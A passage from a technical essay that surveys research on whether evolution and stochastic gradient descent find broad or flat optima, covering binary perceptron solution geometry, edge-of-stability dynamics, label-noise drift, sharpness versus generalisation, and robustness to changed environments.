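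After 1,000 generations, the organisms from the low-mutation populations tended to copy themselves faster. In 12 of the 40 pairs they were more than 1.5 times as fast as their counterparts, and in two of those more than ten times as fast. The researchers then had the two strains in each of these 12 pairs compete at various mutation rates. In every pair, the fast strain won at low rates, and the slow strain drove it to extinction at high ones. In the example that Wilke and Adami plot, the slow strain began to win at a mutation rate of about 1.25, and one could predict this threshold by measuring how each strain's average fitness declined as the rate increased.

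Choosing the pairs with the largest differences in speed made the test harder for the slower strains. By the formula above, a strain can overcome a tenfold difference in speed only at 2.3 or more mutations per copy, even if it tolerates every mutation. But the competitions began with both strains already established, whereas a flat peak must first be found, usually by a single mutant that copies itself more slowly than the rest of the population. Wilke and Adami report a theoretical result that such a mutant has a positive chance of taking over if and only if the strain descended from it would have the higher overall growth rate.

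The evidence from living organisms was weaker. As of 2003, virologists had not clearly shown a slower strain displacing a faster one for this reason. In the most cited experiment, on vesicular stomatitis virus, one strain became dominant when it started as a tenth of the population but not when it started as a thousandth. Chance could explain that result, and so could an advantage that depends on how common the strain is.

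No one knew exactly how the digital organisms became robust. They seemed to rewrite their instructions to be more fault-tolerant, which could involve adding redundancy and giving up highly optimised functions, but they did not need to add inactive code. Like the backup components in the previous section, this suggests that a preference for broad optima need not favour compression.

The main obstacle to applying these theorems to neural networks is that they are about populations. A robust genotype wins because its descendants make up a growing share of the population, whereas SGD usually trains one parameter setting at a time. The closest case in the theory is a very small population, which shows no preference for well-connected genotypes. SGD differs from that case because its noise varies across parameter space, and proofs of a preference for flat minima use this fact, as the next section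 explains.

### Isolated solutions in the binary perceptron

The binary perceptron is a one-layer network whose n weights can only be +1 or −1, and it has to classify m random examples correctly. If we flip the sign of every example whose correct output is −1, the task is to make the weighted sum of each example's inputs at least κ√n, where κ is the required margin. With κ = 0, solutions exist up to a constraint density α = m/n of about 0.833, and beyond it there are almost certainly none. Mathematicians often study a symmetric variant, which requires each sum to lie between −κ√n and κ√n.

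Below the limit, there are many solutions. Perkins and Xu (2021), in *Frozen 1-RSB structure of the symmetric Ising perceptron*, gave a formula for their number in the symmetric variant. With 1,000 weights, 1,000 examples and κ = 1, it gives about 10¹³⁵ solutions among 10³⁰¹ possible settings. Perkins and Xu also proved that at every density, however low, a typical solution is isolated, meaning every other solution differs from it in at least some fixed share of the weights.

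This is because a typical solution only barely satisfies many of its constraints. About √n of the sums are so close to the limit that flipping a single weight could push them over it. The setting with that weight flipped is a solution only if none of them goes over, which has a probability of only about e^(−c√n), for some constant c. For a setting that differs in k weights, the probability is about e^(−c√(nk)). The number of such settings grows with k, but while k is a small enough share of n, there are too few to make up for the low probability.

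It is harder to prove that typical solutions of a typical problem are isolated. Perkins and Xu first picked a solution and then drew random examples that it satisfies. Isolation is easy to prove in that setting, but to extend the result to ordinary random examples, they had to show that the number of solutions is rarely far from its average. Their proof relies on the symmetry of the variant and on an assumption about the shape of an explicit function, which they checked by plotting the function.

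In the original perceptron, the typical number of solutions is expected to be far below the average, so the same argument fails. In *Strong freezing in binary perceptron models*, Gong and Li (2026) instead make the number of examples random, so that the numbers of constraints excluding different sets of settings are independent. Because a constraint can only remove solutions, a standard correlation inequality then completes the proof without controlling the total number of solutions. Their theorem shows that in both versions, at every density, all but a vanishing fraction of solutions are isolated.

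### Where the algorithms end up

Several simple algorithms find solutions quickly, although one would expect isolated solutions to be very hard to find. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) reported that four of these algorithms succeed up to densities between about 0.69 and 0.75, in a time that grows almost in proportion to the size of the problem. The solutions the algorithms found were not isolated, since a random walk starting from one of them could travel a long way while stepping only to other solutions.

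To describe such solutions, Baldassi and colleagues defined the local entropy of a solution W at distance d as

(1/n) · ln(number of solutions that differ from W in a share d of the weights).

In a network with 10,000 weights, a local entropy of 0.05 means there are e⁵⁰⁰ solutions at that distance. An isolated solution has none nearby. Mutational robustness is a similar count, but it includes only solutions one change away. Local entropy also counts solutions further away, including ones that no chain of single changes connects to W.

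Baldassi and colleagues gave extra weight to solutions with many others around them and found regions so dense that, close to their centres, almost every setting is a solution. These regions contain a negligible share of all solutions, so a calculation that gives every solution equal weight misses them. Their method came from statistical physics and is not a proof. The results changed qualitatively at a density of about 0.77, and they speculated that the dense regions break apart there and become hard to find.

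They also studied what happens when another binary perceptron, the teacher, provides the correct outputs. The broad solutions that the algorithms found made fewer errors on new inputs than typical solutions did. But the teacher, which makes no errors, is isolated, so the best solution in this model is narrow.

Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, proved part of this picture. They defined a cluster as all the solutions that can be reached from a given one by changing one weight at a time, where every step is also a solution. At low enough densities, there is almost certainly a cluster that stretches across nearly the whole space of settings, and an algorithm finds a solution in it in about n² steps. The algorithm gives most of the weights arbitrary values, then sets the rest in successive blocks, each time by a majority vote among the constraints furthest from being satisfied.

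The algorithm tends to satisfy its constraints with a margin, which helps explain why it ends in a cluster. If every sum exceeds its limit by a clear margin, many weights can change before any constraint fails. Abbe and colleagues proved that almost all solutions with some margin belong to clusters whose width is a fixed fraction of n, even at densities where no cluster spans the whole space.

The proof by Abbe and colleagues covers only a small part of the range of constraint densities at which the algorithms work. For the original perceptron with κ = 0, the constants in their construction correspond to a density of 0.0001. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Stable algorithms cannot reliably find isolated perceptron solutions* that other algorithms have guarantees up to 0.005 and 0.1, still far below the densities that the heuristics reach in experiments. The theorem also shows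 that the solutions in the cluster are connected, not that they are densely packed. Abbe and colleagues describe the large cluster as a very wide but thin web, in which most changes to a single weight may well lead out of the solution set. A solution can therefore be broad as measured by the width of its cluster but narrow as measured by mutational robustness.

Gong and colleagues proved a result that applies beyond a single algorithm, to stable algorithms in general, meaning those whose output moves only a negligible distance when all the examples change very slightly at random. They showed that such algorithms cannot reliably find isolated solutions. If one did, then after a slight change to the examples its new output would be close to the old one, and exactly one solution would have to lie nearby. Too often, the neighbourhood contains either no solution or more than one.

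A stable algorithm can therefore find an isolated solution at most about 84 per cent of the time. If it almost always finds a solution, it almost never finds an isolated one. This is close to a rigorous version of Wentworth's reachability argument, with the algorithm's stability as its premise. But "not isolated" only means that at least one other solution lies nearby, which is much weaker than lying in a dense region.

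### Why counting solutions fails here

A Bayesian learner with equal prior weight on every setting would pick one of the 10¹³⁵ solutions at random and almost certainly get an isolated one, whereas a stable algorithm that works reliably almost certainly finds a non-isolated one. *Hardness of sampling solutions from the Symmetric Binary Perceptron* (2024) proves that stable algorithms cannot even approximately sample the solutions at random, at any density. The share of solutions with some property therefore doesn't predict whether the solution found will have it. Skalse may still be right that SGD and Bayesian inference are similar in practice for real networks, but that claim needs evidence about those networks. Counting arguments about deceptive AI, which a later section discusses, need the same kind of evidence.

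The perceptron theorems do not apply directly to ordinary neural networks, because the isolated solutions they describe depend on weights that can take only a few values. In a one-layer network with continuous weights and a margin of zero or more, the solutions form a single connected region. Larger networks with more parameters than constraints generally have solution sets of many dimensions, so their solutions are not isolated either. The proofs also assume one layer and examples with no structure to learn. Applying the theorem about stable algorithms to SGD would require a proof that SGD is stable in the same sense.

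The evidence beyond this setting is mostly calculation and experiment. *Learning may need only a few bits of synaptic precision* (2016) found the same pattern for weights with more than two possible values: typical solutions are isolated, but there are rare dense regions of solutions. Baldassi and colleagues trained networks with several layers and about ten million binary weights on images of handwritten digits, and reached an error rate of 1.25 per cent on new images. A random walk from the trained solution again showed that it belonged to a large connected cluster, and it generalised better than the solutions the walk reached later. Abbe and colleagues left open whether such clusters matter for neural networks in general.

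## Does gradient descent end in broad minima, and do these generalise better?

For ordinary neural networks, whose weights vary continuously, the usual argument has two premises: that gradient descent ends in broad minima, and that broad minima generalise better than narrow ones. Either could be true without the other, so they need separate tests.

Researchers have proposed three reasons to believe that gradient descent ends in broad minima: large basins contain more starting points, large steps cannot settle in sharp minima, and noise moves training towards flatter regions. The first reason is true almost by definition, but it concerns the size of basins, and a flat minimum need not have a large basin. In the two-valley example, the sharp minimum has the larger basin once the line extends to 20, and in the XOR experiment most runs ended with fewer than the maximum number of flat directions.

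### The limit that the step size sets

Gradient descent with step size η cannot settle where the curvature exceeds 2/η, because every step then overshoots the minimum and lands further away on the other side (see the section on curvature). With η = 0.01, the limit is 200, which narrowly rules out the sharp solution (10, 0.1) in the (ab − 1)² example.

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) trained networks with full-batch gradient descent, which computes the slope from all the training examples at every step. They tracked the sharpness, their term for the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. As long as the sharpness was below 2/η, where η is the step size, it nearly always kept rising, so training did not stay in flat regions. They named this rise progressive sharpening.

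In one run with η = 0.01, a small image classifier reached a sharpness of 200, and its weights began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction. The swings grew until the loss jumped about 215 steps later. The loss then resumed its fall, with many short rises, while the sharpness stayed at or just above 200. When Cohen and colleagues cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of another run, the sharpness started to climb at once and stopped near the new limit of 300. They call this regime the edge of stability, and they found it in many architectures, including a small transformer trained on text.

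The step size can make a large difference to where training ends. When a standard image network was trained with steps small enough to keep its sharpness below the limit of 2/η, where η is the step size, its sharpness rose from about 6 to 2,228. Ordinary gradient descent would have needed at least 16,622 steps to train it that way. With η = 0.16, for which the limit is 12.5, training took 329 steps.

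So full-batch gradient descent usually moves towards sharper regions rather than flat minima, and the step size η sets a ceiling on the sharpness. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, changes this ceiling. When the carried-over share is 0.9, one common form of momentum raises the ceiling to 3.8/η and another lowers it to about 1.36/η. Progressive sharpening is weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the sharpness tends to drop at the end of training.

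### Why training does not blow up

The two-parameter loss ½yx² − 0.02y shows what keeps the sharpness at the limit. Its curvature in the x direction is y. While x is close to zero, the loss falls as y grows, so gradient descent steadily raises y. With η = 0.01, x begins to swing with growing amplitude once y passes 200. The slope in the y direction is ½x² − 0.02, which becomes positive when x is more than 0.2 away from zero. Each step then lowers y, until y is below 200 and the swings shrink again. Over a whole cycle, x² averages 0.04, which exactly cancels the upward drift of y.

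Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, turned this mechanism into a general description. They averaged out the swings and found that the smoothed path follows the slope of

loss + ½σ² · sharpness,

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings and counts as a constant when one takes the slope. Large swings thus act as a penalty on sharpness. Only one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/η, so one can solve for it without following each swing. If several eigenvalues reach the limit together, a matrix takes the place of σ².

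The resulting curve, the central flow, stayed close to the real path of training in a range of networks and correctly predicted the size of the swings. But the derivation is informal, and it assumes progressive sharpening because nobody has explained why it happens. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022) rigorously explained why gradient descent ends with a sharpness just below 2/η, but only for one simple function that they built for the purpose.

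All of this concerns full-batch training, which engineers rarely use. In SGD, sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value, and no one can calculate a value in advance from step size and batch size (the number of examples per step). But in experiments, larger steps and smaller batches lead SGD to regions of lower sharpness.

### Noise that moves training along the solution set

The third reason applies even when the steps are very small. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied SGD with label noise, in which the correct answer for each example gets a fresh random error at every step. They proved that a solution with no training error attracts this process if and only if it is a local minimum, within the solution set, of

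(1/n) · sum over the n training examples of |behavioural gradient|².

The behavioural gradient, introduced in the section on solution sets, measures how fast the output on one example changes with each parameter. At an exact solution under mean squared error, the average squared length of this gradient over the training examples is half the trace of the Hessian. Label noise favours solutions where this average is small, and therefore solutions with a small trace.

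The (ab − 1)² example shows the drift. Each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − 4η²r², where r is the error at that step, including noise. The model would stay at any solution without noise, because r is zero there. Noise keeps making r non-zero, so a² − b² shrinks towards zero and the model moves along the curve of solutions from (10, 0.1) to (1, 1), where the trace is smallest. This is slow: if η = 0.001 and the noise is ±0.5, a² − b² takes roughly 700,000 steps to halve, and dividing η by ten makes it take a hundred times as many.

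The cause resembles the one at the edge of stability, except that noise, rather than overshooting, moves the parameters back and forth across the valley. If the valley widens in one direction, the slopes on either side push the parameters in that direction on average.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, extended the analysis to the whole drift and to other kinds of noise. Their theorem needs four assumptions:

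- The loss has three continuous derivatives, which strictly speaking excludes ReLU networks.
- The solutions form a smooth surface, and the Hessian has the same rank everywhere on it. This excludes places where valleys cross, the very points that interest singular learning theory.
- Gradient descent with infinitely small steps reaches the surface from every nearby point.
- The step size tends to zero while the number of steps grows like 1/η².

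They also proved that the drift helps in one case. Suppose a rule uses only κ of d available inputs, and each of the model's coefficients is a function of squared parameters. The number of examples needed then grows like κ ln d for SGD with label noise, and like d for gradient descent from certain large starting values.

It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary SGD. When a network fits every example exactly, the gradient of the loss on each example is zero, so sampling examples at random adds no noise and the drift stops. Damian, Ma and Lee used this fact in an experiment in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021). They trained an image classifier on random labels and then on the true ones, which left it with no training errors but only 48 per cent accuracy on new images. Ordinary SGD would have stayed at this solution. SGD that replaced a fifth of the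 labels at random moved to a flatter one, with accuracy within one percentage point of a normally trained network's.

Blanc and colleagues suggested that ordinary SGD might behave similarly on data too difficult to fit exactly, because its noise then persists. Text is probably such data, since the next word is rarely certain. But the errors on such data are unlikely to be equally large everywhere, and this can reverse the effect.

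### When noise leads to sharper solutions

*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, SGD minimises gradient fluctuations, which are proportional to the trace only if the label noise is the same for all outputs. Otherwise, SGD can drift towards arbitrarily sharp solutions, even though much flatter ones exist. Switching to full-batch gradient descent stopped the drift, which confirms that SGD's noise caused it. Progressive sharpening differs because it occurs without this noise.

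A network with three weights, a, c and d, shows how this can happen. Suppose its outputs are ac and ad, and their targets are 1 and 0.01. Every non-zero a gives a solution, with c = 1/a and d = 0.01/a.

| Where the label noise is | Value of a that it favours | Trace of the Hessian there |
|---|---|---|
| Equal in both outputs | 0.84 | 5.7 |
| Only in the second output | 0.1 | 200 |

Noise in only the second output makes that output less sensitive. This requires a small a, and c must then grow to 10 to keep the first output correct. The first output becomes very sensitive to changes in a, but no noise acts on it directly, so little counteracts this sensitivity. A second target closer to zero would make the favoured solution even sharper.

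Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, gave more support to the idea that SGD ends in broad minima. In their simulations, SGD repeatedly escaped from sharp valleys early in training and moved to flatter ones before becoming trapped in a final basin. Stronger noise delayed the trapping and made a flat final basin more likely.

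The two results can both be true, because Yang and colleagues describe jumps between valleys, while the solvable model describes drift within one connected set of solutions. Li and colleagues note that the expected waiting time for a jump grows exponentially with 1/η, so jumps are extremely rare when the steps are very small. Which effect dominates in a large network probably depends on the step size, the batch size and how the errors are distributed, so "SGD prefers flat minima" is too general a claim.

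### Why people expected flat minima to generalise

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, trace the second premise to work by Hochreiter and Schmidhuber in the 1990s, including their 1997 paper *Flat Minima*. The intuition is that the loss on new data resembles the training loss but is slightly shifted. In the two-valley example, a small shift of both valleys would raise the loss much less for a model at the bottom of the wide valley than for one at the bottom of the narrow valley.

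In 2016, Keskar and colleagues reported that networks trained with large batches generalised worse and ended in sharper minima. According to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), Jiang and colleagues ran a larger comparison in 2019, testing more than 40 proposed predictors of generalisation, and found that measures of sharpness were among the best.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* (Foret and colleagues, 2020) introduced SAM, a training method that lowers the loss and the sharpness together. SAM improved results on a range of tasks, but this does not prove that flatness was the cause, since SAM changes the path of training in other ways too.

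### Does sharpness predict test error?

Much of the favourable evidence came from small image datasets. Andriushchenko and colleagues repeated the test with larger datasets and newer architectures. To avoid the problem of rescaling, they mostly used adaptive sharpness, which is the largest rise in training loss when each weight may change by a small fraction of its own size. They then compared models in pairs using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the sharper model of every pair had the higher test error and −1 if the flatter one always did.

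| Models compared | Correlation of sharpness with test error |
|---|---|
| 200 convolutional networks, small images | 0.30 and −0.36 in two versions of the measure |
| 200 vision transformers, small images | As low as −0.68 |
| 56 vision transformers, ImageNet (a large image collection) | Near zero or negative |
| 50 copies of BERT, a language model, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence implies another | At most 0.04 |

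A correlation of −0.68 means that the flatter model made more errors in 84 per cent of pairs. The BERT copies differed only in their random seeds, yet their error rates on one test of unusual sentences ranged from 45 to 95 per cent. Sharpness was almost no help in predicting which copies would fail.

Among convolutional networks trained with the same kinds of image alteration, sharper ones made more errors, as older studies had found. The correlation broke down when Andriushchenko and colleagues compared networks across these groups. A study that varies only the step size and similar settings could therefore find a strong correlation that does not hold more widely.

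The step size also helps to explain why the sign can reverse. In these experiments, large steps generally led to low sharpness, but their effect on generalisation depends on where training starts. They often help a network that starts from random weights, but can harm one that has already learned useful features from a much larger dataset. Among 72 versions of CLIP (a model of images and text) fine-tuned on ImageNet, larger steps changed those features more, and the flatter versions did consistently worse on sketches and other unusual images.

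There may be no single measure of flatness that works for all data. Andriushchenko and colleagues showed this for a linear model in which each coefficient is a product of two parameters. With suitable scaling, average sharpness is the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and worst-case sharpness is the largest of those values. A solution with coefficients 3, 0 and 0 is then flatter on average than one with 1.5, 1.5 and 1.5 (3 against 4.5), but sharper in the worst case (3 against 1.5). Average flatness is the better guide if the true rule uses few inputs, and worst-case flatness is better if it uses many, but we can't tell which is true from the shape of the loss.

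### Flat solutions that only memorise

Even if sharp solutions sometimes generalise, the flattest ones might always do so. Wen and colleagues tested this weaker claim on a task with 30 inputs, each 1 or −1, where the correct output is the product of the first two. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and used 100 of the roughly one billion possible input combinations for training.

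For a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and no biases (constants added to a unit's input), they proved that every flattest solution generalises, given enough examples. This no longer holds when the hidden layer has biases. One of the flattest solutions then has a separate hidden unit for each training example, and each unit stays off for all other inputs, so the network outputs zero for any input outside the training set. Another equally flat solution uses four units to compute the product and makes no errors.

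A network in which four units handle all the examples can be as flat as one in which a hundred units handle one each, because the trace adds up sensitivities example by example. With this architecture, the squared length of the behavioural gradient for an example can't fall below a value that depends only on the size of the input and the correct output. For this task, that gives a minimum trace of about 22.3 in both cases, so flatness in this sense does not favour networks that reuse their units. A ReLU without a bias is active for about half of all inputs, so when there are many examples it cannot easily respond to only one.

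Training showed the same split. When the network had biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but SAM's solution did much worse on new inputs. Wen and colleagues then kept the biases and added a simplified form of layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden units' outputs to a fixed overall size. This network also has flat solutions that only memorise the training data, but SAM found a flat one that generalised almost perfectly. Something other than low sharpness must have led SAM to it, and Wen and colleagues did not know what.

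Flatness is also an unreliable guide to generalisation in larger networks. In *Taxonomizing local versus global structure in neural network loss landscapes*, Yang, Hodgkinson and colleagues trained thousands of models, varying model size, batch size and data quality. Some models trained on wrong labels ended in very flat regions but generalised badly. Other groups of models had almost the same Hessian eigenvalues but different test accuracy. These groups differed in whether a path of low loss connected separately trained models. The best models were both locally flat and connected in this way.

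They suspected that earlier studies had found a correlation because those studies mostly examined reasonably good models trained on reasonably good data. The 2025 experiments by Fan and colleagues, discussed earlier, also support this, though they measured volume instead of curvature. The networks with the largest low-loss regions had the least training data and the worst results.

### Replacing gradient descent with random sampling

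If the volume of good solutions explained generalisation, the search process would hardly matter. Networks drawn at random and kept only if they fit the training data should generalise as well as trained ones. Such sampling is practical only for very small datasets. If a random network gave each example one of two labels by coin toss, it would fit 10 examples about once in 1,000 draws and 30 examples about once in a billion.

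Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared random networks with SGD-trained ones, all with no training errors. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, which Peleg and Hein attribute to SGD rather than the architecture. Greater depth worsened generalisation similarly in random and trained networks, so the harm came from the architecture.

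Volume therefore accounts for the effect of depth in these experiments but not for the effect of width. This bears on the dispute over whether SGD resembles Bayesian inference, because sampling networks at random and keeping those that fit is a form of Bayesian inference. SGD and random sampling can agree on one comparison and disagree on another, even for the same kind of network. Because these experiments need such small training sets, it is hard to tell whether the gap between the two methods grows or shrinks with more data.

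### The basins of large language models

Large language models have far too many parameters for most of these tests, but one can still add random changes to the weights and record when performance drops. Chen and colleagues did this in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025). For each ability they tested, the models performed almost equally well within a certain distance of the original weights, then quickly lost the ability beyond it. This basin shape was clearer in larger models, while a model with half a billion parameters behaved more like the small networks of earlier studies.

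They describe a "basic capability basin", created by pre-training, within which a model keeps its general language skills. Other abilities have their own basins. For Llama and Qwen, two families of openly available models, the basin for safe behaviour was about as large as the basic one, and the basin for coding was smaller.

The flat floor depends partly on how one measures performance. The benchmarks count each answer as right or wrong, so a model can assign less probability to the right answer without any change in its score. When Chen and colleagues used benchmarks based on these probabilities, the landscape was smooth and had no sudden edge.

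Random changes also reveal little about the sharpest directions. Suppose a model has a million parameters, and its loss has a curvature of 200 in one direction and none in the others. A move of length 1 raises the loss by 100 in the sharp direction, but by only 0.0001 on average in a random direction. A model can therefore be in a wide basin by this test and still be at the edge of stability. The basin's width also doesn't show how far fine-tuning can safely move a model, because gradient descent doesn't choose its directions at random.

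A wide basin shows that what a model has learned survives random damage to its weights, but it doesn't show that the model generalises well. In the Pythia models discussed earlier, tolerance to rounding declined as training went on and the models improved.

### Which kinds of breadth the evidence supports

| Kind of breadth | Does search favour it? | Does it improve generalisation? |
|---|---|---|
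| Size of the basin | Yes, if one counts only likely starting points | Does not follow from basin size alone |
| Low largest eigenvalue | Only through a ceiling near 2/η in full-batch training | No general relation, and related measures can have the opposite sign |
| Low trace | Yes, with equal label noise and very small steps | Proved for some simple models and false for others |
| Large volume of solutions | In part, as Peleg and Hein found | PAC-Bayes limits the error of a randomised classifier |
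| Tolerance of random changes | Present in large language models | Not shown by the basins themselves |

The argument that gradient descent generalises well because it finds broad minima works only if gradient descent favours the same kind of breadth that improves generalisation. The trace of the Hessian comes closest to meeting this requirement. In the sparse linear model of Li and colleagues, label noise lowers the trace, and solutions with a low trace need few examples to generalise. But this result depends on equal noise in the labels and on a true rule that uses few inputs, and networks trained in practice need not meet either condition.

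## What would it mean for an optimum to be robust to a changed environment?

Most of the tests in the previous section drew their new cases from the same source as the training data. A robust optimum, in Wentworth's sense, also has to keep working when that source changes. He claimed in *The Plan* that real search finds such optima, and a commenter on the post disagreed.

The commenter argued that gradient descent and evolution have no foresight. Suppose we run a search in some environment and have already decided to change one aspect of it next year. The search proceeds in the same way whichever change we have chosen, because only the present environment affects it. But how robust the result is depends on the change. So a search process can't select for robustness as such. It can select for breadth, which depends only on the present landscape, and any robustness is a by-product. The commenter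 also suspected that breadth and robustness were the same property, since a slightly wrong strategy in a fixed environment resembles a fixed strategy in a slightly different environment.

Wentworth agreed that only breadth matters when a search optimises one fixed function. But he repeated his argument that evolution and SGD work with random samples, and that the differences between those samples should select for robustness.

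Evolution gives a simple example of this effect. Suppose wet and dry years alternate. One genotype doubles its numbers in wet years and halves them in dry ones, while another grows by 20 per cent every year. The first has the higher average growth factor (1.25 against 1.2), but after two years its numbers are back where they started, while the second genotype's have risen by 44 per cent. Selection therefore favours the second genotype, which copes with both kinds of year. If every year so far had been wet, selection would have favoured the first, even if a drought was about to come. So Wentworth is right about variation the population has already experienced, but the commenter is right about new changes.

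### What random batches add to the loss

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, calculated the effect of sampling on SGD. They looked for a modified loss whose smooth downhill path passes through the point that SGD reaches, on average, after one pass through the training data. For step size η, batch size B and n training examples, they found

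L + (η/4) · |∇L|² + (η/4B) · (n − B)/(n − 1) · Γ.

L is the ordinary training loss and ∇L is its slope. Γ measures how much the slope varies between examples, as the average squared distance between a single example's slope and ∇L. The extra terms arise because each batch's step moves the point at which SGD computes the next batch's slope. Averaged over all batch orders, these shifts amount to gradient descent on the squared slopes of the individual batches.

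At an optimum ∇L is zero, so only the last term remains. Suppose two optima have the same loss. At the first, half the examples have a slope of 3 and the other half have a slope of −3. At the second, the slopes are 0.1 and −0.1. With η = 0.1 and single-example batches, the penalty is 0.225 at the first optimum and 0.00025 at the second.

This penalty biases SGD towards optima that are robust in the sense that they need little adjustment when the mix of training examples changes. If the environment changes so that one half of the examples becomes more common, the slopes no longer cancel. The first optimum then has a strong slope towards some other parameter value, while the second has almost none. This bias is a precise version of Wentworth's sampling argument.

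Smith and colleagues tested the explanation on an image classifier. The effect is weak when training uses very small steps, and in that case adding the penalty to the loss by hand improved accuracy on new images. The best weight for the penalty was 1/64, the same as the best step size without it. They also tried taking 16 smaller steps on each batch, which should weaken the effect. Accuracy fell from 93.5 to 88.8 per cent, although they trained for 16 times as many steps.

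The formula describes the average over many runs and assumes that the step size multiplied by the number of batches is small. Smith and colleagues called this an extreme approximation, since large datasets have many batches. Their new images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiments tested ordinary generalisation.

The penalty can't do much more than that, because Γ is an average over the training examples, and situations absent from those examples don't affect it. The penalty also disappears when a model fits every example exactly, because random sampling then adds no noise. Smith and colleagues note that the modified loss then has the same minima as the original. The penalty can still influence which of these solutions training approaches, but it doesn't rank them, because it is zero at all of them.

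### Equally broad, unequally robust

In the a + bx model from the first section, equally broad solutions differed slightly in robustness, but they can also differ greatly. Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In training, the two inputs are always both 1 or both −1, and the correct output is their shared value. For instance, x₁ could encode the shape of an animal in a photograph and x₂ the background, if every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand.

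The training loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 1)², and its Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0 at every solution. If the second input has the opposite sign when people use the model, the loss becomes (w₁ − w₂ − 1)².

| Solution (w₁, w₂) | Training loss | Largest curvature | Loss if x₂ flips in 5% of cases | Loss if x₂ always flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | 0 | 4 | 0.05 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 4 | 0.2 | 4 |

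Any measure of breadth that depends only on the training loss and treats the two parameters alike must give (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same breadth, because swapping w₁ and w₂ turns one solution into the other and leaves the training loss unchanged everywhere. This holds whether the measure uses curvature, volume, the learning coefficient or the size of the basin.

SGD doesn't distinguish them either. The slope on every training example points along (1, 1), so no choice of batches or step size changes w₁ − w₂. Label noise acts along the same direction, and Γ is zero everywhere because all the examples have the same slope. As in the a + bx model, the starting point alone determines which solution training finds.

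If x₂ flips in just 1 per cent of the training examples, the only minimum becomes (1, 0). Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting point, although it corrects the difference between the weights 99 times more slowly than their sum. This supports Wentworth's claim that varied samples select for robustness. But here the ordinary loss selects the robust optimum, and it does so only if the samples include the change.

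The example also partly supports the commenter's idea that a changed environment resembles a changed strategy, since flipping the sign of x₂ has exactly the same effect on the predictions as flipping the sign of w₂. But the same environmental change moves different solutions by different amounts. This one is equivalent to moving the second solution from (0, 1) to (0, −1), while (1, 0) stays where it is. Robustness therefore depends on the particular parameter change, if any, that is equivalent to the new environment, whereas breadth describes how a solution tolerates parameter changes in general.

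Two solutions can also be equally robust when one is broader than the other. In the earlier (ab − 1)² example, any change in the inputs affects the flat setting (1, 1) and the sharp setting (10, 0.1) equally. In larger models, broader solutions can even be less robust, as they were among the fine-tuned CLIP models.

### Worst-case loss and regret

One way to define robustness precisely is to choose a set of distributions near the training distribution P and find a solution's highest expected loss under any of them. The solution is distributionally robust if this worst-case loss is low.

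Which solution is most robust depends on the set of environments allowed, much as curvature depends on the metric. If x₂ may flip in up to 5 per cent of cases, (1, 0) is the most robust solution in the table. Suppose instead that one input or the other may flip, in at most 5 per cent of cases overall. The worst-case loss is then 0.2 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), and 0.05 for (½, ½), which is now the most robust.

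Some natural choices leave out the changes that matter most. For example, the set of all distributions Q whose KL divergence from P, KL(Q‖P), is below some limit excludes any Q that produces a case P never does, because the divergence is then infinite. Whatever the limit, the set contains no distribution in which the two inputs disagree. It covers only changes in how often familiar cases occur, which is the kind of change Γ relates to. A distance based on how far the inputs themselves have to move would include the flips.

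The other common definition uses regret, which is a solution's loss in an environment minus the lowest loss any solution could achieve there. A system is robust in this sense if its regret is at most δ in every environment of some family. The two definitions disagree when the environment becomes harder for every solution. If a drought halves the fitness of even the best possible organism, an organism whose fitness also halves may have no regret. Wentworth's wording, that fitness should not fall sharply after a small change, is closer to a limit on the worst-case loss. But researchers have used regret to prove what information a robust system must contain.

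### Causal models from low regret

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, describe an environment as a network of variables, with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each value of a variable given its direct causes. A local intervention changes one variable by a rule that ignores all the others, for instance by fixing it at 1 or reversing its sign. The agent observes some of the variables, knows which intervention has taken place, and makes a decision that earns it a utility. Their theorems assume that:

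- the agent's regret is at most δ under every local intervention on the environment's variables, and under every random mixture of such interventions;
- the decision affects the utility directly and not by changing the environment, as when a doctor makes a diagnosis or a model labels an image;
- some changes in the environment alter the best decision.

Under these conditions, the agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model of every variable that influences the utility. The model is exact if δ is zero. For small δ, its errors grow in proportion to δ, and it may omit weak causal links. The theorem holds for almost all environments. The exceptions require finely tuned parameters. For example, one variable might affect only the spread of another, when the utility depends only on the second variable's average.

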